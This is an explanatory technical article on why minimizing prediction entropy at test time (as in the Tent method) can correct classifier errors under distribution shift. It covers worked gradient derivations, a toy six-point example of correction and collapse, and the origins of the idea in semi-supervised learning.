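# Why minimizing prediction entropy can correct errors under distribution shift

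## What is prediction entropy, and what does minimizing it at test time involve?

Test-time adaptation updates a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, using unlabeled inputs. One of its earliest forms adjusts a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, so that its predictions become more confident. This lowers their entropy, a quantity from information theory that measures how far a prediction is from full confidence. On many kinds of degraded images, the classifier makes fewer mistakes after this adjustment, even though the procedure never uses the correct labels.

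Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For each photograph the network computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training uses photographs with a known class $y$, and gradient descent changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is 0.36 when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 when it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. The loss falls only when the probability of the correct class rises.

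Prediction entropy has a similar formula, but $y$ does not appear in it:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

For the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The more confident prediction (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.39 nats. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and its maximum is the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.10 nats for three. It does not depend on which class gets which probability. A prediction of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), which favours "dog", also has an entropy of 0.80 nats, so you cannot tell from the entropy which animal is in the picture.

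### Corrupted photographs as a test

A classifier can do well on photographs like those in its training set and badly on others. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024) defines distribution shift as a difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training data (the source) and in the data the model meets later (the target). Most work on test-time adaptation concerns covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. For example, fog changes nearly every pixel of a photograph of a dog, but the correct label is still "dog".

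*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard way to measure the damage. It applies 15 algorithmic corruptions to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and most have an everyday counterpart. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves, and frost when ice forms on the lens. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 test conditions. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for two collections of much smaller images, with 10 and 100 classes and 10,000 test images each. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to test how a model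 handles corruptions it has not seen.

ResNet-50, a common image network with 50 layers, misclassifies 23.9% of the clean ImageNet validation images. Its error rises to about 61% on ImageNet-C, according to *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020).

The severity level matters a good deal when interpreting such numbers, because an error at level 5, the harshest, is a different quantity from an average over all five levels, even on the same dataset. Many papers report only level 5, as *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) still does. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, omits level 5 because the damage often hides the object altogether. At any level, synthetic corruptions do not cover everything that varies in the real world. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer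 Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) lists several later benchmarks built to fill the gaps, including one whose corruptions respect the three-dimensional layout of the scene and one in which the corruption changes continuously.

### How Tent works

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced Tent, short for "test entropy", the method that made entropy minimization a test-time technique. Researchers in semi-supervised learning had long used the same loss during training, alongside a loss on labeled examples. Tent uses it alone, after training, without access to the source data.

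To follow the procedure one needs to know what a normalization layer does. Inside an image network, each layer produces many channels, and each channel is a map of how strongly some feature appears across the image. Batch normalization rescales every channel in two steps. It subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and then it multiplies by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned shift $\beta$:

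$$x' = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In ordinary use, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed values from the training data. Under fog or noise the channel values drift, the stored statistics no longer center them, and every later layer receives inputs on a scale it never met in training. Tent discards the stored statistics and then repeats the following cycle:

1. A batch of unlabeled target images arrives (64 at a time for ImageNet-C in the original experiments, 128 for the smaller datasets).
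2. The network processes the batch. At each normalization layer it computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ afresh from these images.
3. The softmax outputs serve as the predictions for this batch.
4. Tent computes the entropy of those predictions over the batch, and the gradient of that entropy with respect to every $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
5. One step of gradient descent changes $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$, and $\beta$ likewise, where $\eta$ is a small step size. All other weights stay as they were.

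Because the model predicts in step 3 and updates in step 5, each batch benefits immediately from its own statistics, but the entropy update helps only later batches. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues ran each batch through the network again after the update, so the update could help that batch too. The final version omits this second pass by default to save computation.

That cycle is online adaptation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines this as adaptation in which the model sees each batch once and keeps what it learned from earlier ones. Tent can also run offline, updating the model on the whole test set before making its final predictions. On ImageNet-C, the offline version has a somewhat lower error, 42.3% against 44.0% online.

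Updating only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ changes less than 1% of the parameters and also helps protect what the model learned. The source data is no longer available, so the weights are the only record of that learning, and a loss without labels could easily damage them. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model, and that updating only the last layer helped at first but reduced performance as optimization continued.

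### Why entropy looked like a usable signal

Two observations on CIFAR-100-C motivated the choice of entropy as the loss. When Wang and colleagues grouped an unadapted model's predictions by entropy, the groups with lower entropy had lower error rates. Across test conditions, average entropy and average cross-entropy loss (computed with the true labels, for analysis only) both rose as the corruption grew more severe. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures put the conditions in exactly the same order.

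These two observations are decent evidence that entropy can indicate how much a shift has reduced a model's accuracy. They are weaker evidence that minimizing entropy corrects errors, because both concern a model that has not been adapted. Confident predictions may be right more often than uncertain ones even if making an uncertain prediction more confident does not correct it.

The more relevant comparison is between the change in entropy that Tent produces and the accompanying change in loss. Their rank correlation over the 75 corruption conditions is only 0.22. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues report that entropy and loss mostly fall together, but that in some conditions entropy falls while loss rises.

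### How much of the gain comes from the entropy step

Tent minimizes entropy and also recomputes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on the target images. The recomputation requires no loss or gradient, and it was already known to help a great deal. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as a standalone method, as did Schneider and colleagues, both within weeks of Tent. Any explanation of why entropy minimization corrects errors has to start from the improvement that remains after subtracting the effect of this recomputation.

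Wang and colleagues report both baselines. The table gives error rates in percent, and its last two columns show the differences between neighbouring figures. The first two rows are for offline adaptation at severity 5, and the third is for online adaptation, averaged over all severities. The last three rows are for digits, with SVHN (photographed house numbers) as the source and MNIST (handwritten digits), MNIST-M (the same digits on photographic backgrounds) and USPS (digits from US mail) as the targets. These three use one offline pass over the target data.

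| Shift | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | Points gained from statistics | Points gained from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8 | 17.3 | 14.3 | 23.5 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 24.6 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 59.5 | 49.9 | 44.0 | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 18.2 | 15.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| SVHN to MNIST-M | 39.7 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| SVHN to USPS | 19.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

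On CIFAR-10-C, the error falls from 40.8% to 14.3%. Nearly nine tenths of that improvement comes from the statistics, and entropy minimization contributes only the last three points. Entropy minimization accounts for slightly under two fifths of the gain on ImageNet-C and more than half on the digits. The statistics matter most when the shift is a corruption of the same images, and much less when the target is a different kind of image.

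Other groups have found similar gains from new normalization statistics. Schneider and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7% by changing only the statistics. With batches of only eight images, they reached 48.6% by blending the new statistics with the stored ones. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports an increase from 39.2% to 48.7%. But the effect depends on the model. When Schneider and colleagues tested networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, new statistics made no difference to one and slightly lowered the accuracy of a larger one.

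The entropy step removes 17% of the errors that remain on CIFAR-10-C after the statistics step, and about 12% on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. (The Tent paper gives 18% for ImageNet-C, which seems to be left over from an earlier version with a weaker baseline of 51.7%. Going from that baseline to the offline error of 42.3% is an 18% reduction.) How the table divides the improvement between the two steps also depends on counting the statistics step first. When Wang and colleagues kept the old statistics and ran only the entropy step, errors rose, in some cases so much that the result was no better than with new statistics alone. The entropy step seems to need a model that the new statistics have already partly corrected.

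Two further experiments suggest that the entropy step does something different in kind from replacing the statistics. Wang and colleagues compared the internal features of four models on noisy CIFAR-100 images. New statistics moved the features back toward those of clean images, while Tent moved them away from the clean features and toward those of an "oracle", a model optimized on the true target labels. The researchers also updated the model on one set of target images and measured the error on another, and found that the effect carried over. The error on CIFAR-100-C fell from 37.3% to 34.2% because the set used for updating was larger. With sets of equal size, the difference was under 0.1 points.

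Minimizing entropy at test time does not always reduce error. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are test sets that other researchers made by repeating the collection procedures of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The unadapted model has a higher error on them than on the original test images, and Tent does not lower it. When Tent adapts a digit classifier from MNIST to SVHN, the error rises from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### The puzzle

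Minimizing entropy uses no information about which class is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that for a single image, the loss has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. This reduces entropy to zero without changing the prediction, even if it is wrong. They instead minimize entropy over a whole batch by adjusting parameters that all the images share, so the model cannot simply sharpen each prediction independently.

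Sharing does not rule out a worse solution, however. If every $\gamma$ goes to zero, the network's output no longer depends on the image, and the shifts $\beta$ can then push that one output toward a confident class. A model that answers "dog" with probability 1 for every photograph would be wrong nine times out of ten on the ten classes of CIFAR-10-C. Researchers call this outcome collapse. Its average entropy is zero, the same as that of a model that is certain and always right, so the entropy loss alone cannot distinguish the two. The drop from 17.3% to 14.3% must therefore depend partly on factors outside the loss: the trained model from which the updates start, the arrangement of the target images, and the path that a few small gradient steps take.

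## How can sharpening predictions change a wrong answer?

If entropy minimization could freely adjust the logits for one photograph, it would never change the predicted class, only make it more probable, even if it were wrong. This follows from the gradient of entropy with respect to a single logit.

Raising one logit changes every probability, because the softmax divides by a sum over all classes:

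$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k)$$

Here $\delta_{ck}$ is 1 when $c$ and $k$ are the same class, and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -\sum_c (\log p_c + 1)\,p_c(\delta_{ck} - p_k) = -p_k(\log p_k + 1) + p_k\sum_c p_c(\log p_c + 1)$$

The last sum equals $1 - H$, so the terms without a logarithm or an entropy cancel:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_k} = -p_k(\log p_k + H)$$

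A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes each logit $z_k$ by $\eta\,p_k(\log p_k + H)$. The logit rises if $p_k$ is above $e^{-H}$ and falls if it is below. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for cat, dog and fox, this threshold is 0.45. A step of size 1 raises the "cat" logit by 0.31 and lowers the "dog" and "fox" logits by 0.16 and 0.15.

### Why a single prediction keeps its top class

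Entropy is a weighted average of the values $-\log p_c$, and the smallest of these belongs to the top class. So $H$ is at least $-\log p_{\text{top}}$, which means $\log p_{\text{top}} + H$ is never negative and the top logit never falls. For any less probable class $k$, both $p_k$ and $\log p_k + H$ are smaller. If $\log p_k + H$ is positive, that class's logit rises by less than the top one. If it is zero or negative, the logit does not rise. The top class's lead therefore grows, whatever the step size. *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026) proves the same property.

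Now suppose the photograph shows a cat and the model gives it probabilities of 0.1 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.2 for fox. One free step of size 1 changes these to 0.07, 0.79 and 0.14. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.65 nats, but the cross-entropy loss on the true label rises from 2.30 to 2.65. In *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class. When CLIP misclassified images with severe frost, the correct class often scored only slightly below the wrong top class. Sharpening such a prediction by itself widens the gap that a correction would have to close.

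In a real network, the logits cannot move independently, so minimizing entropy on a single image can change its predicted class. Suppose the probabilities are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, the threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.35, and the weights can move only the second logit. Because 0.39 is above the threshold, descent would raise that logit, and the second class would overtake the first. But nothing in that image's entropy makes the new class more likely to be the right one. If updates improve accuracy consistently, the useful information has to come from elsewhere, most likely from the other inputs that share the same weights.

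### How one input moves another

With two classes, a single logit $z$ is enough, and the probability of the positive class is $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function. The entropy gradient becomes

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

The logit depends on the weights $\theta$, which all inputs share. A small descent step on the summed entropy therefore changes the logit of input $j$ by approximately

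$$\Delta z_j \approx \eta \sum_i z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\;\nabla_\theta z_i \cdot \nabla_\theta z_j$$

Each term of this sum has two parts. The first is the direction and strength with which input $i$ sharpens its own prediction. The second, the dot product, is large when a change in the weights affects the outputs for inputs $i$ and $j$ in the same way. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) works through the linear case, in which the second part is the dot product of the two inputs' feature vectors. Sharpening the prediction for an image correctly classified as negative then lowers the logit of every image with similar features, including one wrongly classified as positive. If that logit falls far enough, the model classifies the second image correctly.

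The same sum can also make the classes harder to separate. For the linear case, *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* derives a condition under which a step brings the mean logits of the two classes closer together. The condition uses the dot product between the features of the input used for the update and the difference between the classes' mean feature vectors (positive minus negative). The step has this effect if the sign of the dot product disagrees with the predicted class. Roughly, this happens when, for example, the model predicts the positive class for an input whose features point toward the negative class.

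The size of an input's entropy gradient depends on the model's confidence. An input exactly on the decision boundary contributes no gradient because its logit $z$ is zero. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, find that the gradient peaks at a logit of about 1.54, or a probability of 0.82, and then decays almost exponentially. At a probability of 0.99, it is only about a fifth of its peak. A confident mistake therefore produces little gradient of its own, so its correction must come mostly from other inputs.

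One of the original Tent experiments fits this account well. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so one image provides thousands of predictions that share the same weights. Wang and colleagues trained a model on scenes from a video game and tested it on photographs of real streets, measuring the overlap between predicted and true regions. The model scored 31.4% with new normalization statistics and 36.4% with ten Tent steps on each image separately. Adapting to a single image can therefore work if the image provides many predictions.

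### Six points on a line

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from direct calculation. A model classifies points on a line with $p(+\mid x) = \sigma(2(x-b))$, so it labels points to the right of the boundary $b$ as positive. Only $b$ can change, and it starts at 0. The true negatives are at −1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, and the true positives are at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0. The model misclassifies only the point at 0.2.

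Moving $b$ to the right lowers every logit by twice the distance, so the gradient of the summed entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{db} = 2\sum_i z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The table shows each point's contribution to this gradient. The right half shows the contributions after all six points have moved 1.6 to the right, with $b$ still at 0.

| Point | True class | p(+) | Contribution | Point after the move | p(+) | Contribution |
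|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | negative | 0.12 | −0.42 | 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| −0.5 | negative | 0.27 | −0.39 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | negative | 0.60 | 0.19 | 1.8 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 2.0 | positive | 0.98 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | positive | 0.99 | 0.07 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3.0 | positive | 1.00 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | −0.38 | | | 1.03 |

In the original positions the gradient is −0.38, so a descent step of size 1 moves $b$ to 0.38. The boundary has now passed the point at 0.2, whose predicted probability of being positive drops from 0.60 to 0.41. The model now classifies all six points correctly, although the update used no labels.

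Each point pushes the boundary $b$ away from itself. The misclassified point pushes $b$ to the left, which would make the model more confident in the wrong label. To change class, the point has to pass through a probability of 0.5, where its entropy is highest, so its own gradient opposes the correction. The two correctly classified negatives push $b$ to the right, and they outweigh the misclassified point because they lie close enough to the boundary to push hard. The positives also push $b$ to the left, but only weakly, because the model is already very confident about them.

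After the correction, the point at 0.2 pushes $b$ to the right along with the other negatives. The next steps take $b$ to 0.90, 1.05 and 1.01, and it settles at about 1.02, inside the wide gap between 0.2 and 2.0. The summed entropy falls from 1.77 to 1.38 nats, although the prediction for the point at 2.0 becomes less sharp. Its probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88 because the boundary is now nearer to it. In semi-supervised learning, the preference for boundaries in such gaps is called low-density separation.

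Descent may move $b$ into a gap other than the one between the classes. If the misclassified negative were at 1.0 instead of 0.2, $b$ would stop at about 0.26, in the gap between −0.5 and 1.0, and the point would stay misclassified.

The example also overstates how much the correction depends on correct predictions in real networks. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press et al., 2024) found that adapting a model only on images it had initially misclassified still improved its accuracy on held-out images.

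### The same points, moved to the right

After the move of 1.6, the six points have the same spacing and gap, and a boundary at 2.62 would separate them as well as 1.02 did before. But all six now lie to the right of $b$, so the model classifies them all as positive, and they all push the boundary to the left. The gradient is +1.03. The first step takes $b$ to −1.03 and the second to −1.42. After that, $b$ keeps falling by less each step, and the model continues to misclassify the three negatives with growing confidence.

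You couldn't detect this failure from the entropy. The summed entropy starts at 1.00 nats, drops to 0.26 after one step and then approaches zero. At the correct boundary it would be 1.38 nats, higher than at the start. The two versions of the example differ in where descent begins, but in both the correct boundary is only a local minimum, because entropy approaches zero as $b$ moves far enough in either direction.

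By the same arithmetic, $b$ starts moving the wrong way well before every point is on the same side. This happens once the points have shifted right by more than about 0.38. At that shift, the model still classifies two of the three negatives correctly.

Kang and Guo prove a general version of the collapsed case. If every input in a batch has the same top class, the average probability of that class is at least $e^{-\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the batch's mean entropy, so this average approaches 1 as the mean entropy approaches zero. In the moved example, this lower bound is 0.85 before the first step and 0.96 after it. Kang and Guo also describe how a corruption can give every image the same top class in a model like CLIP. If the corruption makes the images' embeddings (the vectors that the network compares with the class texts) all point in nearly the same direction, the class whose text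 is closest to that direction can come first for every image.

Collapse can start even from a model that makes no mistakes. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues consider a larger group of inputs with logit $-a$ and a smaller group with logit $+a$, where each update shifts all the logits by the same amount. If $a$ is at most about 0.77, or 68% confidence, gradient descent eventually puts every input in the larger group's class, whatever the step size, because the larger group contributes more terms to the gradient. Their result assumes that all inputs respond equally to the update, so it gives sufficient conditions for collapse but does not imply that unequal classes always cause it.

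The example in which every point moves by 1.6 may also help explain why Tent did worse when it kept the old normalization statistics. If the model first subtracts the batch mean, the shift cancels out, because the mean moves by 1.6 too. New statistics can therefore return the boundary to a position where the entropy step helps.

### Three ways for entropy to fall

In the example, entropy can fall because the boundary $b$ moves into the gap or because it moves off to one side. Entropy also falls if the boundary stays where it is and all the logits are multiplied by a number greater than 1. Doubling the logits changes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, which lowers the entropy from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. This doesn't change any decisions, because the classes stay in the same order.

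In *EVA-0*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the fall in entropy comes from scaling. They adapted a vision transformer, a type of image network, to heavily blurred ImageNet-C images, then recomputed the entropy after rescaling every logit vector to the same length, the average for the unadapted model. Ordinary gradient descent lowered the raw entropy from 3.39 to 1.50 nats and the rescaled entropy from 3.33 to 2.65, so a little over a third of the drop remained once scaling was removed. Collapse can also lower the rescaled entropy, because it changes the relative sizes of the logits, but accuracy rose from 35.6% to 55.3%, so the model evidently did not collapse.

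Chen and colleagues also tried an optimizer that estimates its updates from random changes to the weights, without computing gradients. It lowered the raw entropy to 2.43 but the rescaled entropy only to 3.20, so they conclude that it mostly inflated the logits. Accuracy still rose 11 points to 46.7%, and scaling the logits cannot account for any of that gain. Evidently, many decisions can change while the rescaled entropy hardly changes, so the size of its drop is a poor measure of how much has been corrected.

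Even scaling is harmless only if it multiplies all of an input's logits by the same factor. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that an update which lengthens one image's logit vector also changes other images' logits through the shared weights, and may not scale them all by the same factor. In its experiments, adapting models only to lengthen their logit vectors reduced accuracy to zero for every model tested.

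### Which parameters may move

If the only adjustable parameter is the temperature, a single constant that divides all the logits, entropy minimization can only scale them, which makes the model more confident without correcting or introducing any mistakes. If only $b$ can change, as in the six-point example, entropy minimization can't scale the logits, but it can still correct errors or cause collapse. Both result from changing $b$, so freezing $b$ to prevent collapse would also prevent correction.

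Tent updates the normalization parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which is more than a single parameter but less than the whole network. These parameters act on whole channels, so they cannot easily sharpen the prediction for one image without affecting many others. They can still lower entropy in all three ways. If the last normalization layer feeds the classifier directly, doubling that layer's $\gamma$ and $\beta$ doubles the embedding and therefore the logits, except for the classifier's fixed offsets. Changing $\beta$ alone can shift the logits of every image by the same amount, much as $b$ does in the example.

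The best restriction also depends on the shift. Updating all the weights never helped in the Tent ablations, but Wang and colleagues report that updating most of them helped on VisDA-C, where a model trained on rendered 3D objects has to recognize real ones. Adapting only the normalization parameters lowered the error from 56.1% to 45.6%, while adapting every layer except the final classifier lowered it to 39.6%. Freezing the classifier fixes the class boundaries in embedding space, but the earlier layers can still move the images' embeddings across them. Correcting a large distribution shift may require more flexible changes to the embeddings than channel-wise scaling and shifting can produce.

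Another approach leaves the parameters free and changes the entropy loss. Chen and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-50 on a stream of corrupted images whose mix of classes changed abruptly. Tent reduced accuracy from the unadapted model's 31.4% to 23.8%. Making the loss insensitive to the length of the logit vector raised it to 31.7%, and also subtracting a running average of the logits raised it to 48.0%. With the average subtracted, the loss no longer rewards a constant preference for some classes. For the six moved points, subtracting the average logit would place the boundary used in the loss at 2.63, inside the correct gap, because each class has three points and their average falls between the two groups.

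## How did entropy minimization arise in semi-supervised learning?

Entropy minimization began as a way to use unlabeled data during training. In semi-supervised learning, a few training examples have labels and many more do not, usually because labeling takes an expert's time. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed fitting a classifier to both groups at once by maximizing

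$$C(\theta) = \sum_{i\ \text{labeled}} \log p_{y_i}(x_i;\theta) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i\ \text{unlabeled}} H\big(p(x_i;\theta)\big)$$

The first sum is the log-likelihood of the known labels, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. The second is the prediction entropy on the unlabeled inputs, weighted by $\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary supervised training.

### Why unlabeled inputs need an assumption

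A discriminative classifier models only the probability of each class given an input. An unlabeled example could belong to any class, so its likelihood is the sum of all the class probabilities. That sum is 1 whatever the weights are, so its logarithm is zero and unlabeled examples add nothing to the log-likelihood. They can influence the classifier only if we assume that the positions of the inputs give some information about their classes.

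Grandvalet and Bengio based their assumption on results that O'Neill published in 1978 and Castelli and Cover in 1996, which show that unlabeled examples carry less information as the classes overlap more. Suppose we know the densities $q_1(x)$ and $q_2(x)$ of two classes, and the only unknown is the share $\pi$ of examples that belong to the first. Fisher information measures how much one observation narrows down $\pi$. For an unlabeled input it is

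$$I(\pi) = \int \frac{(q_1(x) - q_2(x))^2}{\pi q_1(x) + (1-\pi)\,q_2(x)}\,dx$$

If the two densities are identical, the numerator is zero everywhere and the input carries no information about $\pi$. If they do not overlap, the integral equals $1/(\pi(1-\pi))$, the same information as in a labeled example, because the input determines its class. For two uniform densities that share half their range, the information is half that of a labeled example.

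### Low overlap as a prior

Unlabeled data are therefore most useful when the classes barely overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio turned this into a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that represents one's beliefs before seeing the labels. They measured overlap by the conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$, the average uncertainty about the class once the input is known, which is near zero when the input almost determines the class.

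Their prior has to satisfy one condition, that the expected value of $H(Y|X)$ equals some small constant. Many distributions satisfy it, so they chose the one that assumes the least beyond the condition, which has the form

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-\lambda H(Y|X)}$$

By Bayes' rule, the log posterior of the weights is the log-likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant. This gives $\log p(y \mid x, \theta) - \lambda H(Y|X)$. Computing $H(Y|X)$ exactly would require the density of the inputs, so Grandvalet and Bengio replaced it with an average over the unlabeled examples. The resulting criterion is $C(\theta)$, with the constants absorbed into $\lambda$. The weights that maximize it are the maximum a posteriori estimate.

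The derivation gives a reason to minimize entropy if the classes are well separated, but it cannot show that they are. It also does not guarantee accurate probabilities. In *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, a working paper from the same year, Grandvalet and Bengio warn that the criterion pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, which tends to make them overconfident. They recommend it for finding the decision boundary, which depends only on the order of the class probabilities.

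### Gaussian clouds and faces

In the main experiment, each of two classes was a Gaussian cloud of points in 50 dimensions. The distance between the clouds varied so that the best possible classifier would have an error between 1% and 20%. Training sets had 50, 100 or 200 labeled examples and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabeled ones. Averaged over all 75 settings, logistic regression trained on the labeled examples alone had an error of 14.9%, and adding the entropy term lowered it to 14.1%. With every label known, the error would have been 10.4%, so the entropy term removed a little under a fifth of the extra error caused by the missing labels. It helped most when the classes overlapped least, as the statistical results predict.

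The main competitor was a generative model, which describes how the inputs of each class are distributed and so can learn directly from unlabeled inputs. Grandvalet and Bengio gave it the correct form, two Gaussian distributions, and started its fitting procedure from the true parameters. Even so, its average error was 15.6%, worse than ignoring the unlabeled data, because it has far more parameters to estimate. It outperformed the entropy method only at very large sample sizes, with about 100 unlabeled examples for every labeled one.

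The generative model did much worse when its assumptions were slightly wrong. When 2% of the points came from a much wider distribution, it did worse at every sample size than logistic regression trained only on the labeled examples. Entropy minimization kept improving with more unlabeled data. With 50 labeled examples, its error fell from 8.5% with 50 unlabeled examples to 6.6% with 1,500.

In the last artificial experiment, the two clouds stayed where they were, but the true class boundary ran through the middle of both, so the gap between them had nothing to do with the classes. The generative model's error rose steadily with more unlabeled data, while the entropy method did about as well as training on labels alone. The entropy method avoided this harm because Grandvalet and Bengio used the labeled data to choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They trained on part of the labeled data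 and measured the error on the rest, and this procedure set $\lambda$ close to zero, which left the entropy loss with little influence.

The results were less encouraging on real data, a set of 375 photographs of faces showing seven expressions, with a tenth of them labeled. The entropy term lowered the error from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. People misclassify about 20% of the same images. A nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar labeled one, had an error of 63.1%. Grandvalet and Bengio suggest that it often matched the person instead of the expression, since the collection has several pictures of each person. If so, the photographs cluster by person rather than by expression.

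### The cluster assumption and low-density separation

*Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) defines the cluster assumption as the expectation that two points in the same cluster probably share a class. The assumption allows a class to consist of several clusters but rules out clusters that commonly mix classes, like the clouds with a boundary through the middle.

Chapelle and colleagues also give an equivalent statement, low-density separation: the decision boundary should lie where there are few inputs. A boundary that ran through a dense region would cut a cluster in two and put many of its points in different classes. Conversely, a boundary that leaves every cluster whole has to pass between clusters, where inputs are sparse. In their example of handwritten digits, an image exactly on the boundary between "0" and "1" would probably look like a very elongated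 zero, which people rarely write.

Neither statement specifies which low-density region the boundary should pass through. If a class has two clusters, the gap between them also has low density, and a boundary there would mislabel one cluster without cutting through either. This happened in the variant of the six-point example where the boundary stopped in a gap between two negatives.

Entropy minimization favors decision boundaries in sparse regions because a smooth classifier has to be uncertain near its boundary. In the six-point model, the entropy is 0.69 nats for a point on the boundary, 0.37 at distance 1, and 0.09 at distance 2. A boundary through a dense group of points therefore produces much higher entropy than one through a gap. The loss needs no estimate of the input density because the unlabeled points already show where the dense regions are.

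The argument assumes that the model's predictions change smoothly with the input. If the model can switch from one class to the other over an arbitrarily short distance, almost any boundary that does not run exactly through a data point has low entropy. Grandvalet and Bengio recognized this and added a separate penalty on large weights in their experiments.

### Other routes to a sparse region

Transductive support vector machines pursue the same goal without using probabilities. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with a flat boundary and makes the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest labeled example, as large as possible. Vladimir Vapnik proposed including the unlabeled test points in the margin. Since their labels $y_j^*$ are unknown, the method searches for them too:

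$$\min_{w,\,b,\,y^*} \tfrac12 \lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b)\ge 1,\quad y_j^*(w\cdot x_j + b)\ge 1$$

Here $i$ indexes the labeled points and $j$ the unlabeled ones, $w$ and $b$ define the boundary, and each $y_j^*$ is −1 or +1. The margin is $1/\lVert w\rVert$, so a small $w$ means a wide empty band around the boundary. A softer version allows some points inside the band but penalizes them.

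With $u$ unlabeled points there are $2^u$ possible labelings, and exact solvers can handle fewer than 100 unlabeled points in reasonable time. In his chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, Thorsten Joachims describes a local search that handles up to 100,000. It first labels the points with an ordinary support vector machine, then repeatedly swaps the labels of one positive and one negative point whenever the swap improves the objective. The weight of the unlabeled points starts low and grows during the search.

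Swapping labels in pairs keeps the share of positive labels constant. Joachims explains that this is necessary because, in text classification, the labeling with the largest margin usually puts every test document in the same class. Researchers using support vector machines thus had to guard against this kind of collapse long before anyone minimized entropy at test time.

The method works especially well on text. Two articles on nuclear physics may share no informative words, but each may share words with a third, so topics form clusters. Joachims cites an experiment on newsgroup articles in which the transductive version almost halved the error with only 16 labeled examples. But it did significantly worse than an ordinary support vector machine at predicting the functions of proteins.

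Chapelle and Zien (2005), in *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation*, took two further approaches and also combined them. The first made the transductive objective smooth enough for gradient descent, which removed the need to search over discrete labels. The second changed the distances between points so that a path across a sparse region counts as long, then trained an ordinary support vector machine with those distances.

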